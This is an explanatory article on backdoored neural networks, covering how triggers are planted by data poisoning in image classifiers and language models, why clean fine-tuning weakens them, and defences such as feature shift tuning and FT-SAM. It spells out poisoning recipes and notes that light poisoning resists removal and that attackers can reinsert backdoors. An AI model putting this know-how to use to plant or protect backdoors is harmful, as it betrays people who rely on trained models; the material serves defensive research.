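# How fine-tuning on clean data erases backdoors in image classifiers and smaller language models

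## Backdoors, clean fine-tuning and how erasure is measured

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone trains into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger may be a patch of pixels in a picture or an odd phrase in a text. The network works normally on inputs without the trigger, but gives an output the attacker chose when the trigger is present. Backdoors are a practical concern because training is expensive, so many people hand it to a cloud service or download a trained network from a public repository, and they rarely know what went into it.

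The owner of a network that may contain a backdoor can train it a little longer on data without triggers. This takes little compute, and the backdoor often weakens or stops working. That is rather odd, because the data contain no examples of how the network should behave when the trigger is present.

The evidence comes from networks that are small by current standards. A network's size is its number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The image classifiers have from under a million to some tens of millions of weights. Text encoders the size of BERT, a 2018 Google model that turns a sentence into numbers for a classifier, have from a hundred million to a few hundred million. The generative language models, which write text, have up to about 13 billion. The results may not carry over to larger models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant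 Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models.

### Poisoning a small classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 50,000 training photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats, ships and aeroplanes. To plant a backdoor, an attacker stamps a three-by-three-pixel checkerboard in the bottom right corner of one photograph in ten, changes the labels of the stamped photographs to "aeroplane", and trains a classifier on the whole collection. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) built such a classifier with roughly 200,000 weights. It classified 85.65% of ordinary test images correctly and labelled every stamped one "aeroplane".

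This works because training has no way to distinguish honest labels from false ones. For each image, the network outputs a probability for every class. The loss is a number that is large when the labelled class gets a low probability, and training searches for weights that make the average loss small. For about 45,000 of the images, recognising the object lowers the loss. The other 5,000 have only the checkerboard in common and are all labelled "aeroplane". Weights that recognise objects but let the checkerboard override everything else give a low loss on both groups, so training tends to arrive at them without the attacker having to write a rule.

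The recipe comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The paper describes an idealised version with two networks side by side, one to recognise objects and one to detect the trigger, and a final layer that picks between their outputs. An attacker usually cannot add parts to a design that the customer has specified, but Gu and colleagues showed that a single network can do all of this with the weights it has. They first tested a handwritten-digit classifier with about 281,000 weights. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. For each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another, at most 0.09% of the stamped images escaped the false label. They also poisoned a street-sign detector, then photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it. The detector classified it as a speed limit sign with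 95% confidence.

Language models can be backdoored with a far smaller share of poisoned data than one image in ten. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Ordinary testing misses all this because a careful buyer checks a network on images held back from training, and those images have no checkerboards on them. In the digit experiment, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and for some it was slightly lower. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared several triggers on three larger designs and also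 concluded that accuracy alone rarely reveals a poisoned model. The buyer could test with the trigger only if she knew what it was.

### Gradient steps and fine-tuning

Training proceeds by gradient steps. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight, and that entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight grew slightly. A step moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

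w ← w − ε∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss on a small batch of examples, and ε for the learning rate, which sets how far a step goes. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Many recipes add weight decay, a steady pull towards zero whose strength is a second number, λ:

w ← (1 − ελ)w − ε∇L(w)

Under weight decay even a weight that has no effect on the loss shrinks a little at every step.

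Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained network, usually on less data and for a shorter time than the original training. In clean fine-tuning, every example is free of triggers and correctly labelled. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) was among the first papers to test clean fine-tuning against backdoors, and describes it as a small amount of local retraining.

Weight decay alone would shrink an otherwise untouched weight by only about 1% during Li and colleagues' fine-tuning of the aeroplane classifier. They gave the defender 5% of the clean training data, or 2,500 photographs, and trained for ten epochs in batches of 64, which is about 400 steps. The weight decay was 0.0001, and the learning rate began at 0.1 and fell tenfold after every two epochs. The 1% figure accounts for their use of momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

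It also matters which weights fine-tuning updates. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) update the whole network in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, which is what "fine-tuning" normally means without qualification. Gu and colleagues instead took a backdoored detector of American street signs and retrained only its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The backdoor partly survived. Accuracy on Swedish signs was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it, whereas a detector that never had a backdoor, retrained in the same way, reached 70.2% on triggered signs.

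### What counts as erased

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the network gives the attacker's output. In the running example, it is the share of checkerboarded test images that the network labels "aeroplane". If the test includes real aeroplanes, a flawless classifier with no backdoor has an ASR of about 10% on a ten-class problem, because it labels them correctly. Truong and colleagues therefore leave out images of the target class, since the ASR is meant to measure how often the trigger changes an answer.

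For text, researchers have to define what counts as the attacker's output. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger and measured the share of triggered passages in which it switched. They also tested phrases that resembled the trigger without matching it. A model that switches after those too has learned a less specific rule than the intended backdoor.

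Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A low attack success rate (ASR) means little unless clean accuracy is also known, because a ruined network seldom gives the attacker's answer either. Li and colleagues saw something close to this in one run of a repair method that trains the network to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself. After one epoch, the ASR had dropped from 100% to 1.4%, but clean accuracy was 47%. After the second epoch, clean accuracy had recovered to 78% and the ASR had risen to 9.8%. The ASR alone would therefore have overstated the repair after the first epoch.

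The third quantity is the baseline ASR, the score of a comparable network that never had the backdoor. It can be above zero because a trigger can cause errors in such a network by covering part of the picture. When Gu and colleagues put their yellow square on street signs, the accuracy of a detector without the backdoor fell from 90% to 82%. For attacks like this one, which aim for any wrong answer, Liu and colleagues define the ASR as one minus the ratio of triggered accuracy to clean accuracy. By that formula, the detector's baseline ASR is nearly 9%.

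An invented example shows how the three quantities are used together. Four backdoored classifiers each start with 86% clean accuracy and 100% ASR, and their owners then try to repair them.

| Repaired network | Clean accuracy | ASR | Baseline ASR | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small patch as trigger | 84% | 3% | 2% | Erased |
| B, small patch as trigger | 31% | 2% | 2% | Ruined: it labels most pictures "frog" |
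| C, small patch as trigger | 84% | 12% | 2% | Weakened |
| D, large sticker as trigger | 84% | 12% | 11% | Erased |

B is the best of the four if judged by ASR alone. C and D have the same ASR and clean accuracy but different baselines, where the baseline is the ASR of a network that was never backdoored. C's ASR is above its baseline, so the trigger still affects it, while D's is no higher than its baseline.

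A backdoor is erased when the ASR falls to about the baseline, and the repair counts as successful only if clean accuracy has roughly held. How much accuracy loss is acceptable is a matter of judgement. Erasure describes only the network's behaviour, so a network may pass this test and still carry traces of the backdoor in its weights.

Not all published studies apply such a strict standard, and many report no baseline. They also differ in the share of poisoned data, the network design and the amount of clean data the defender may use. *BackdoorBench* (2024), which ran 11,492 pairings of attack and defence on common code, attributes unfair comparisons and sometimes false conclusions to such differences. If one paper reports an ASR of 5% and another reports 15%, the gap may be due more to the set-up than to the defence.

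### Forgetting without contradiction

Neural networks easily forget what they learned earlier when they train on new data that do not include it. This is called catastrophic forgetting. In the classic demonstration, from 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9). Once it had mastered them, they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten and to zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen suspected that the cause was the network's use of a single set of weights for every task. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of the field, reports that modern networks have the same weakness.

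The sums in the second lesson did not contradict those in the first. For example, 2 + 5 = 7 is consistent with 1 + 5 = 6. Judged by its answers, the network still forgot the sums with 1 from the first lesson. French adds a caution about this measure, because later experimenters found that a network that seemed to have completely forgotten its old lesson could often relearn it very quickly.

Clean fine-tuning resembles the second lesson, with the stamped photographs as the material dropped from the course, but the resemblance is limited and doesn't yet explain why the backdoor weakens. Suppose two classifiers give identical outputs on every clean photograph, but one ignores checkerboards and the other labels anything with a checkerboard "aeroplane". Their losses on clean data are equal, so under Bayes' rule those data favour neither classifier. Yet when Li and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored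 network on clean photographs, its ASR fell from 100% to about 17%, while clean accuracy fell by only about four points. None of those photographs paired a checkerboard with its correct label, so it is unclear why training on them should change how the network responds to a checkerboard.

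## What Bayesian conditioning predicts when no example contradicts the backdoor

Bayes' rule predicts that clean fine-tuning should leave the backdoor as strong as it was. This appears false for Li and colleagues' classifier, whose attack success rate (ASR) fell to about 17%. Finding the fault requires setting out the argument and its assumptions.

### Why the odds do not move

Two hypotheses describe how photographs might get their labels. Under hypothesis C (clean), the label always names the object in the picture. Under hypothesis B (backdoor), the label is "aeroplane" if there is a checkerboard in the corner and names the object otherwise. Each hypothesis gives a probability to every possible label y for a photograph x, written p_C(y|x) and p_B(y|x). *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a backdoored function in much this way,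 as one that differs from the original function on the trigger but on at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs. We assume for now that ε is zero, so B and C agree on every ordinary photograph.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of a hypothesis h is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the labels that turned up:

P(h | data) ∝ P(h) × p_h(y₁|x₁) × p_h(y₂|x₂) × …

Dividing the line for B by the line for C removes the constant of proportionality:

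P(B | data) / P(C | data) = P(B) / P(C) × [p_B(y₁|x₁) / p_C(y₁|x₁)] × [p_B(y₂|x₂) / p_C(y₂|x₂)] × …

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, P(B) / P(C) is the prior odds, and the product of the brackets is the likelihood ratio. None of the defender's 2,500 photographs has a checkerboard on it, so B and C give each photograph's label the same probability. Every bracket therefore equals 1, whether that probability is high or low, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. They would still be equal after ten million clean photographs.

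The order of the data makes no difference either, since multiplication gives the same product in any order. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point this out for the general case in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. A Bayesian who sees the poisoned data first and the clean photographs afterwards reaches the same posterior as if the two had been shuffled together. McCloskey and Cohen's network, by contrast, forgot what it had learned first.

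Bengio and colleagues prove that when observations are independent draws from one source, the weight of the true theory tends to 1, provided that no two theories give the same probabilities to everything observable. B and C fail this condition on clean photographs, so the theorem does not guarantee that a Bayesian will converge on the truth, however much clean data it sees. The same paper discusses another such pair of theories. Under one, a signal means that harm has occurred, and under the other, it means only that a device has recorded harm. Bengio and colleagues note that while the device works, the ratio of the two posterior weights stays at the ratio of the priors.

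Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use the same step in a proof in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They study a Bayesian that imitates trusted people. Its hypotheses are computer programs, and its prior halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. For each program, they construct a twin that makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event and then behaves completely differently. If the twin is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the original's weight and keeps that fraction until the event happens, however much training data the Bayesian sees. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) contains a version for agents that learn from their own actions. An agent that never acts deceptively gets no evidence about how often deception is caught, so any belief it might hold about that frequency is stable.

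### Grue emeralds and stamped photographs

Philosophers have known this problem since the mid-twentieth century as Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Call an emerald grue if it is green and has already been observed, or blue and has not yet been observed. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" predicts that the next one will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue. Neth points out in *Random Emeralds* that the two hypotheses give the evidence the same likelihood, so any reason to prefer green must lie in the prior. B is a grue-like hypothesis in which the checkerboard corresponds to "not yet observed".

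When no example contradicts the backdoor, the prediction depends heavily on the prior, as a two-emerald example in *Gruesome predictions* (Neth, 2026) illustrates. One observer gives a probability of one third each to "both green", "both blue" and "one of each". After seeing a green emerald, this observer expects the second to be green with probability 2/3. A second observer calls an emerald grue if it is green and seen first, or blue and seen second, and gives a probability of one third each to "both grue", "both the reverse of grue" and "one of each". After seeing the same green emerald, this observer expects the second to be green with probability 1/3.

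Neth gives a reason to assign grue a low prior. If the emeralds come up in random order and their colour doesn't depend on when someone observes them, every ordering of a given number of green and blue emeralds is equally probable. The grue hypothesis requires one particular ordering, with all the green emeralds first. For 50 emeralds and a switch from green to blue after the fifth, its prior can be at most 1 in 2,118,760.

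That argument does not apply well to backdoors. Neth excludes the case of a shady broker who supplies the emeralds and also sells bets on the colour of the next one. An attacker with a trigger is much like that broker, since the checkerboard does not appear at random. Christiano and colleagues face a related difficulty in asking whether a defender can recognise a triggered input. They show that if the attacker can choose the trigger freely, the original and backdoored functions can be so symmetrical that no test works. They break this symmetry by choosing the trigger at random after the original function is fixed.

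A low prior on B would make little difference, because the poisoned training set contained strong evidence against C. Suppose B gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.99 on a stamped cat and C gives it 0.01 (both figures are invented). Each stamped cat labelled "aeroplane" then multiplies the odds on B by 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so each one contributes about 4.6 nats of evidence, where one nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. Four such photographs would more than cancel a prior of one in a million.

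Li and colleagues' attacker stamped a checkerboard on 5,000 photographs. If the choice was random, about 4,500 of them showed something other than an aeroplane, and together these provide about 20,700 nats of evidence for B, the hypothesis that a checkerboard means "aeroplane". A Bayesian who had trained on that collection would be almost certain of B, and would remain so after seeing clean photographs.

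### Models as mixtures

A Bayesian does not have to choose between hypotheses. She predicts with their average, weighting each by its posterior weight:

p(y|x) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(y|x)

Here pᵢ is the prediction of hypothesis i, wᵢ is its posterior weight, and the weights sum to 1. If B and C are the only hypotheses and B has weight w, the combined prediction is w p_B(y|x) + (1 − w) p_C(y|x). Under Bayesian conditioning, training data can change the weights wᵢ but not the predictions pᵢ.

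Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe language models in these terms. A model trained on text from many sources, they reason, can be written as a sum of components, one per source, and some sources are nastier than others. Grouping the components gives

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ is the ill-behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part and α is the weight of P₋ before anyone has typed a prompt. Their main theorem is that if α is above zero at all, and the two parts differ enough, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋.

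The proof treats the prompt as evidence. A sentence that is more probable under P₋ than under P₊ raises the weight of P₋ by the likelihood ratio, exactly as a training example would. If each well-chosen sentence multiplies the odds by e^β on average, the number of sentences needed is about

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/δ + log 4)

where δ is how far short of P₋ the behaviour may fall. Because α enters only through its logarithm, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only about 7/β sentences. For a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Meta's open language model, Wolf and colleagues estimated (log 1/α)/β at about three sentences. The estimate is rough. Nobody can extract the true P₋ from a model, so they used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly in its place.

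Wolf and colleagues conclude that alignment training is not safe against hostile prompts if it makes a behaviour rarer without removing it. They do not prove that training cannot bring the weight α to zero. However, exact conditioning cannot bring a positive α to zero as long as P₋ gives the training data some probability, since a positive weight times a positive likelihood is still positive.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the Bayesian picture to fine-tuning itself. It suggests that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Formally, it treats each later training example as evidence about the assistant's character, which shifts weight toward characters that would have given the example's response and away from those that would have responded differently.

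Taken literally, this view also implies that clean fine-tuning leaves a backdoor intact, because a character who answers normally except after a trigger phrase would have given every response in the clean data. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how completely it explains assistants' behaviour. They cite experiments that fit it, such as one in which training a model to write insecure code made it express hostile intentions on unrelated topics. In those experiments, however, some characters are more likely than others to produce the training examples, whereas a backdoored character and a clean one are equally likely to produce examples without a trigger.

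### How fast a small difference in fit adds up

So far B and C have fitted the clean data equally well. But real networks have limited capacity, and a network that looks for checkerboards may be very slightly worse at recognising cats. Suppose B's average log-probability for the correct label is 0.001 nats lower than C's. If C gives the correct label a probability of 0.9000, B gives it about 0.8991. No accuracy test on a few thousand images would reveal such a gap.

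A gap of 0.001 nats per photograph adds up to 2.5 nats over 2,500 photographs, which multiplies the odds on B by exp(−2.5), or about 0.082. If B starts with a weight of 0.3, its odds fall from 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, to 0.035, and its weight falls to about 0.034. The starting weight of 0.3 is far below what the stamped photographs would justify, but it makes the change easy to see. With a gap of 0.0001 nats per photograph, the factor is exp(−0.25), or 0.78, and the weight falls only to 0.25.

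| B's shortfall per clean example | Start 0.3, after 2,500 examples | Start 0.3, after 25,000 examples | Start 0.999, after 2,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.999 |
| 0.0001 nats | 0.25 | 0.034 | 0.9987 |
| 0.001 nats | 0.034 | 6 × 10⁻¹² | 0.988 |

The weight is so sensitive to fit that it can shift with differences nobody would normally measure. In Bengio and colleagues' analysis, when one theory is true, each example is expected to raise its log-odds by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the theories, which measures how much their predictions differ.

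The middle column of results assumes 25,000 different photographs, but Li and colleagues went through the same 2,500 ten times. Seeing a photograph again gives a Bayesian no new evidence, but gradient descent takes another step each time, so in this respect ten epochs might act like ten times the evidence.

In the last column, 2,500 clean examples only slightly weaken a hypothesis that starts with strong support. Even a starting probability of 0.999 is modest compared with the 20,700 nats of support from the stamped photographs. At 0.001 nats per example, offsetting that support would take about 20.7 million clean photographs.

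### Attack success is a poor gauge of weight

The ASR roughly equals w, the weight of B, for a model that samples its answers at random from its own probabilities, though not for every model. Suppose the two-hypothesis mixture is given a stamped cat, and B is sure of "aeroplane" while C is sure of "cat". The mixture gives "aeroplane" a probability of w, so a sampling model produces the attacker's answer on a share w of such inputs. For that model, a fall in ASR from 100% to 17% would mean that w fell from about 1 to about 0.17.

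An image classifier, however, reports the most likely class instead of sampling. It labels the stamped cat "aeroplane" when w is above one half and "cat" when w is below. If w falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the ASR drops from 100% to 0%, though B has lost only a third of its weight. That change in w takes 0.81 nats of evidence, or about 810 clean photographs at a gap of 0.001 nats per photograph. But if w fell from 0.999 to 0.51, the ASR would stay at 100%.

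The ASR can be between 0% and 100% because C's confidence varies from picture to picture. If C gives "cat" a probability c and "aeroplane" a probability near zero, the mixture outputs "aeroplane" whenever c is less than w/(1 − w), which is 0.67 at w = 0.4. So if C gave the right answer a probability below 0.67 on 17% of the test images, a weight of 0.4 would produce an ASR of 17%.

In generative language models, the prompt also shifts the components' weights. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Suppose a component for such documents has a weight of 0.00016% too, and the trigger phrase is a billion times more probable in them than in ordinary text (an invented figure). A prompt containing the phrase then raises the odds on the poisoned component from 1.6 in a million to 1,600 to 1, so a component with almost no weight before the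 prompt can produce an ASR near 100%.

A collapse in the ASR therefore does not by itself refute the Bayesian account. The weight may already have been near the threshold, so a tiny difference in fit could push it over. The probability the network gives to the attacker's answer is a better measure than the ASR because it moves before the top answer changes. But the Bayesian account cannot easily explain a collapse after poisoned training that should have put B thousands of nats ahead.

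### The assumptions behind the prediction

The prediction that clean data leave a backdoor untouched needs four assumptions, each of which can be checked against how networks actually train.

1. The learner retains all past evidence. The stamped photographs must go on counting after the attacker's data are gone. The defender never shows them to the network again, so their influence survives only in the network's parameters, which every gradient step alters.

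2. B and C fit the clean data equally well. A gap of a thousandth of a nat is enough to matter over a few thousand examples. The gap could also favour B, as the low clean error of some of Gu and colleagues' digit classifiers suggests, and clean data would then strengthen the backdoor.

3. The clean data contain nothing like the trigger. This is the assumption that Christiano and colleagues' ε is zero. Suppose instead that one ordinary photograph in 10,000 has a corner that B would treat as a checkerboard. A set of 2,500 then includes at least one such photograph with a probability of 22%. With its correct label, and the probabilities used for the stamped cat, it counts against B by 4.6 nats, as much as 4,600 ordinary photographs at a gap of 0.001. A backdoor that also responds to near-copies of its trigger is more exposed to accidents of this kind.

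4. The mixture weights wᵢ change only through likelihood, and the hypotheses themselves do not change. Weight decay already sits awkwardly with this, because its pull does not depend on the data. Fine-tuning may also damage a component without favouring its rival. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) makes a case of this sort about language models fine-tuned on harmful data. It compares their questionnaire answers in various roles with those of the original models and of models fine-tuned on harmless data. The paper proposes that harmful fine-tuning can degrade a model's ability to keep characters distinct, besides shifting weight among them. If clean fine-tuning can degrade p_B in a similar way, a backdoor could stop working although no example had counted against it.

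## Plain fine-tuning of image classifiers

Clean fine-tuning erases some backdoors in image classifiers within one epoch and leaves others almost intact after a hundred. Whether it erases a particular backdoor can depend on the defender's training settings.

The defender chooses which layers to train, how much clean data to use, the learning rate and the number of epochs. Linear probing takes less computation than training the whole network because it trains only the last layer, which turns the network's features (its internal description of an image) into class scores. Defenders commonly use clean data equal to 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, trained on that much data for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, which is about 1,000 gradient steps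 with batches of 256.

The attacks differ mainly in their triggers. BadNets stamps a small patch, such as a checkerboard, on the picture. Blended mixes a faint copy of one fixed image into the whole picture. WaNet warps the picture slightly, LF adds a smooth pattern, and Input-aware generates a different trigger for each picture. SSBA also generates a different trigger for each picture, but its triggers are nearly invisible. Label-consistent attacks never change a label and stamp only pictures that already belong to the target class. The attacker usually poisons 10% of the training set.

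### Three ways to receive a backdoored network

Sha and colleagues argued in 2022 that fine-tuning is all a defender needs, and tested the claim in three situations.

In the encoder setting, the user downloads a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and adds a small classifier for her own task. An attack called BadEncoder trains the encoder to give triggered images nearly the same numbers as a picture the attacker chose. Sha and colleagues trained such an encoder on CIFAR-10 and moved it to STL-10, another ten-class dataset. The ASR was 99.8% when they trained only the added classifier, but 12.7% after one epoch of training the whole network. Chance gives about 10% if images of the target class are counted, so little of the backdoor's effect remained. The user has to train on her own task anyway, so erasing the backdoor requires no extra step.

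In transfer learning, a user downloads a trained classifier, replaces its last layer and trains the model on new classes. Sha and colleagues moved classifiers from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, to CIFAR-10. The attacker's target class does not exist in the new task, so they measured the share of triggered images that still ended up in one class. For the BadNets attack, ordinary fine-tuning cut that share from 94.5% to 37.8% in one epoch, but it was still 22.1% after 100 epochs.

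In the standalone setting, the user keeps the classifier for the task it already performs. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned such a classifier on the whole clean training set at the original learning rate of 0.001. After 100 epochs, the Blended attack still had a success rate of 97.8%.

That last result is close to what Bayesian conditioning predicts, and the Bayesian argument applies most directly in the standalone setting. There, the clean photographs belong to the original task, so a backdoored classifier and a clean one can fit them equally well. In the other two settings, the new task changes what the network must output, so the weights must change whether or not there is a backdoor.

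### A learning rate that rises and falls

Sha and colleagues then kept the data and changed the learning rate. Their method, super-fine-tuning, works as follows:

1. The learning rate starts at 0.0003 and climbs in a straight line to 0.1, a hundred times the ordinary rate.
2. It returns to 0.0003, and the cycle repeats for the first ten epochs.
3. The peak then drops to 0.001, and the cycles continue for the remaining epochs.

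The learning rate averages about 0.05 over the first ten epochs, fifty times the ordinary rate. The idea for this schedule came from trials with constant rates. A rate of 0.1 removed the backdoor within one epoch but also reduced clean accuracy. Lower rates preserved accuracy but weakened the backdoor much more slowly, or not at all. The schedule therefore alternates between steps large enough to disrupt the backdoor and steps small enough to restore clean accuracy.

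In the transfer setting, super-fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets to 9.6% within three epochs, with clean accuracy at 93.6%. On the standalone classifier, it cut the ASR of Blended from 99.7% to 8.2% in about five minutes on one GPU, with clean accuracy at 93.7%. Both rates are below the 10% expected by chance. However, Sha and colleagues found that an attacker can reinsert the backdoor faster than they could insert one into a clean network.

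The standalone defender had the same photographs under both schedules, but one run ended at 97.8% and the other at 8.2%, so the photographs cannot explain the difference. Bayes' rule has no learning rate, and a Bayesian who saw the same data would reach the same posterior under either schedule.

### Clean data and the number of steps

Super-fine-tuning needs a good deal of clean data. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set, it cut the ASR of the Blended attack to 4.4%, but with 10% the ASR stayed at 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 can make up for having less data. On CIFAR-100, also with 10% of the data, the higher rate cut the Blended ASR from 98.8% to 0.4%. But it also lowers accuracy, which fell from 91.9% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10.

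Zhu and colleagues varied the amount of clean data used for ordinary fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. BadNets was easy to erase at every amount, with an ASR of 1.2% when the defender had 10% of the training set, 1.7% with 5% and 6.1% with 1%. For LF, the ASR was 69%, 94% and 99% with the same amounts. But they always trained for 100 epochs, so a defender with a tenth of the data also took about a tenth of the gradient steps, and the experiment does not separate the effect of less data from that of fewer steps. The results are also noisy. Against the Trojan attack, another visible patch, fine-tuning left an ASR of 99.6% with 10% of the data, 35.5% with 5% and 99.7% with 1%.

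### Light poisoning is harder to remove

The experiments suggest that heavily poisoned networks are easier to clean than lightly poisoned ones. One would expect the opposite, because with the probabilities assumed earlier, poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 gives a Bayesian about 20,700 nats of evidence for the backdoor, while poisoning 1% gives only about 2,070.

*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin et al., 2023) compared poison rates, the share of the training set that is poisoned, from 0.5% to 20%. At 10% and above, both linear probing and full fine-tuning worked against BadNets, Blended and SSBA, and linear probing brought the attack success rate below 5%. Both methods failed at poison rates of 5% and below. At 1%, linear probing left the attack success rate unchanged or slightly higher.

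Min and colleagues attribute this to where the features of triggered images lie. They drew two-dimensional maps of the features for the Blended attack. At a poison rate of 10%, the triggered images formed their own cluster, which a new last layer can separate from the target class. At 1%, they were mixed in with real members of the target class, so a last layer that recognises aeroplanes will also label triggered images "aeroplane".

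To test this explanation, they replaced the last layer with random weights, so that the features would have to change. In one version they then trained the whole network. In the other they froze the random layer and trained only the layers before it, which forces those layers to adapt to it. The table gives the ASR at a poison rate of 1%. Its last column shows the results for feature shift tuning, the method they eventually proposed.

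| Attack | Before | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Random last layer, all trained | Random last layer, frozen | Feature shift tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 16.7% | 3.2% | 0.01% |
| Blended | 98.1% | 99.0% | 82.4% | 61.2% | 8.5% | 0.2% |
| SSBA | 79.5% | 82.4% | 30.2% | 21.0% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| Label-consistent | 99.2% | 100% | 94.8% | 89.9% | 65.0% | 0.3% |

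Freezing the random layer works better than training it, which supports the explanation. But freezing lowered clean accuracy from 94.7% to 91.8%, averaged over poison rates of 1% and 0.5%.

*BackdoorBench* also found that heavy poisoning can make a backdoor easier to remove. As the poison rate rises, the ASR left after fine-tuning first climbs and then drops sharply. The paper attributes the drop to the network fitting the clean data less well, which makes the gradients larger, so fine-tuning moves the weights further. Before fine-tuning, a network with a label-consistent backdoor classified 99% of the defender's photographs correctly at a poison rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%.

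That example may be a special case. A label-consistent attack stamps the trigger only on pictures of the target class, which is a tenth of CIFAR-10, so at a poison rate of 10% every training picture of that class has the trigger. The network was not trained on any clean pictures of the class and probably gets many of them wrong. Clean pictures of the class then contradict what the network has learned. Zhu and colleagues' figures fit this reading. Their label-consistent network started with a clean accuracy of 84.6%, about nine points below the Blended one, and fine-tuning raised it to 90.4% while cutting the ASR from 99.9% to 10.8%.

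Studies also disagree about whether heavy poisoning makes Blended easy to remove. At a poison rate of 10%, ordinary fine-tuning left its ASR at 97.8% in Sha and colleagues' study and at 82.2% in Zhu and colleagues'. Min and colleagues got a better result, possibly because they tried learning rates up to 0.03 or because they used a slightly different network.

### Feature shift tuning

Feature shift tuning starts from a random last layer and trains the whole network, with an extra term that keeps the last layer from returning to its backdoored weights. If w stands for the weights of the last layer, w₀ for their backdoored values and L for the loss on clean data, the method minimises

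L + α⟨w, w₀⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

Because the length of w is fixed, the inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ depends only on the direction of w. It is largest when w points in the same direction as w₀ and smallest when w points the opposite way. The coefficient α, 0.2 for CIFAR-10, sets how strongly this term counts relative to the clean loss.

Min and colleagues ran the method for ten epochs on 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Across 19 combinations of attack and poison rate, with poison rates of at most 5%, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 87.8% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%. The method worked even with 50 clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the average ASR was 0.2%, but accuracy fell further, from 85.2% to 79.7%.

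### Shrinking the large weights

Zhu and colleagues investigated why ordinary fine-tuning stalls on the Blended attack. They compared each neuron's output on the same pictures with and without the trigger, and found that the neurons most affected by the trigger tended to have the largest weights. Fine-tuning barely changed those weights. The gradients were small because the network already fitted the clean data, and they were no larger for the backdoor neurons than for the rest.

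Their method, FT-SAM, adds sharpness-aware minimisation to fine-tuning. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation lowers it at the worst point nearby, so it favours weights that still work after a disturbance. Each step has two parts. The first finds a disturbance δ that raises the clean loss as much as possible within a budget ρ. For weight i, with gradient gᵢ, it is approximately

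δᵢ = ρ wᵢ²gᵢ / √(Σⱼ wⱼ²gⱼ²)

The second part computes the gradient at the disturbed weights and applies it to the original ones:

w ← w − ε∇L(w + δ)

Because of the factor wᵢ², if two weights have the same gradient and one is ten times as large, its disturbance is a hundred times as large. A network that depends on a few large weights has a high loss under such disturbances, so training tends to shrink those weights and make the network depend more evenly on all its weights.

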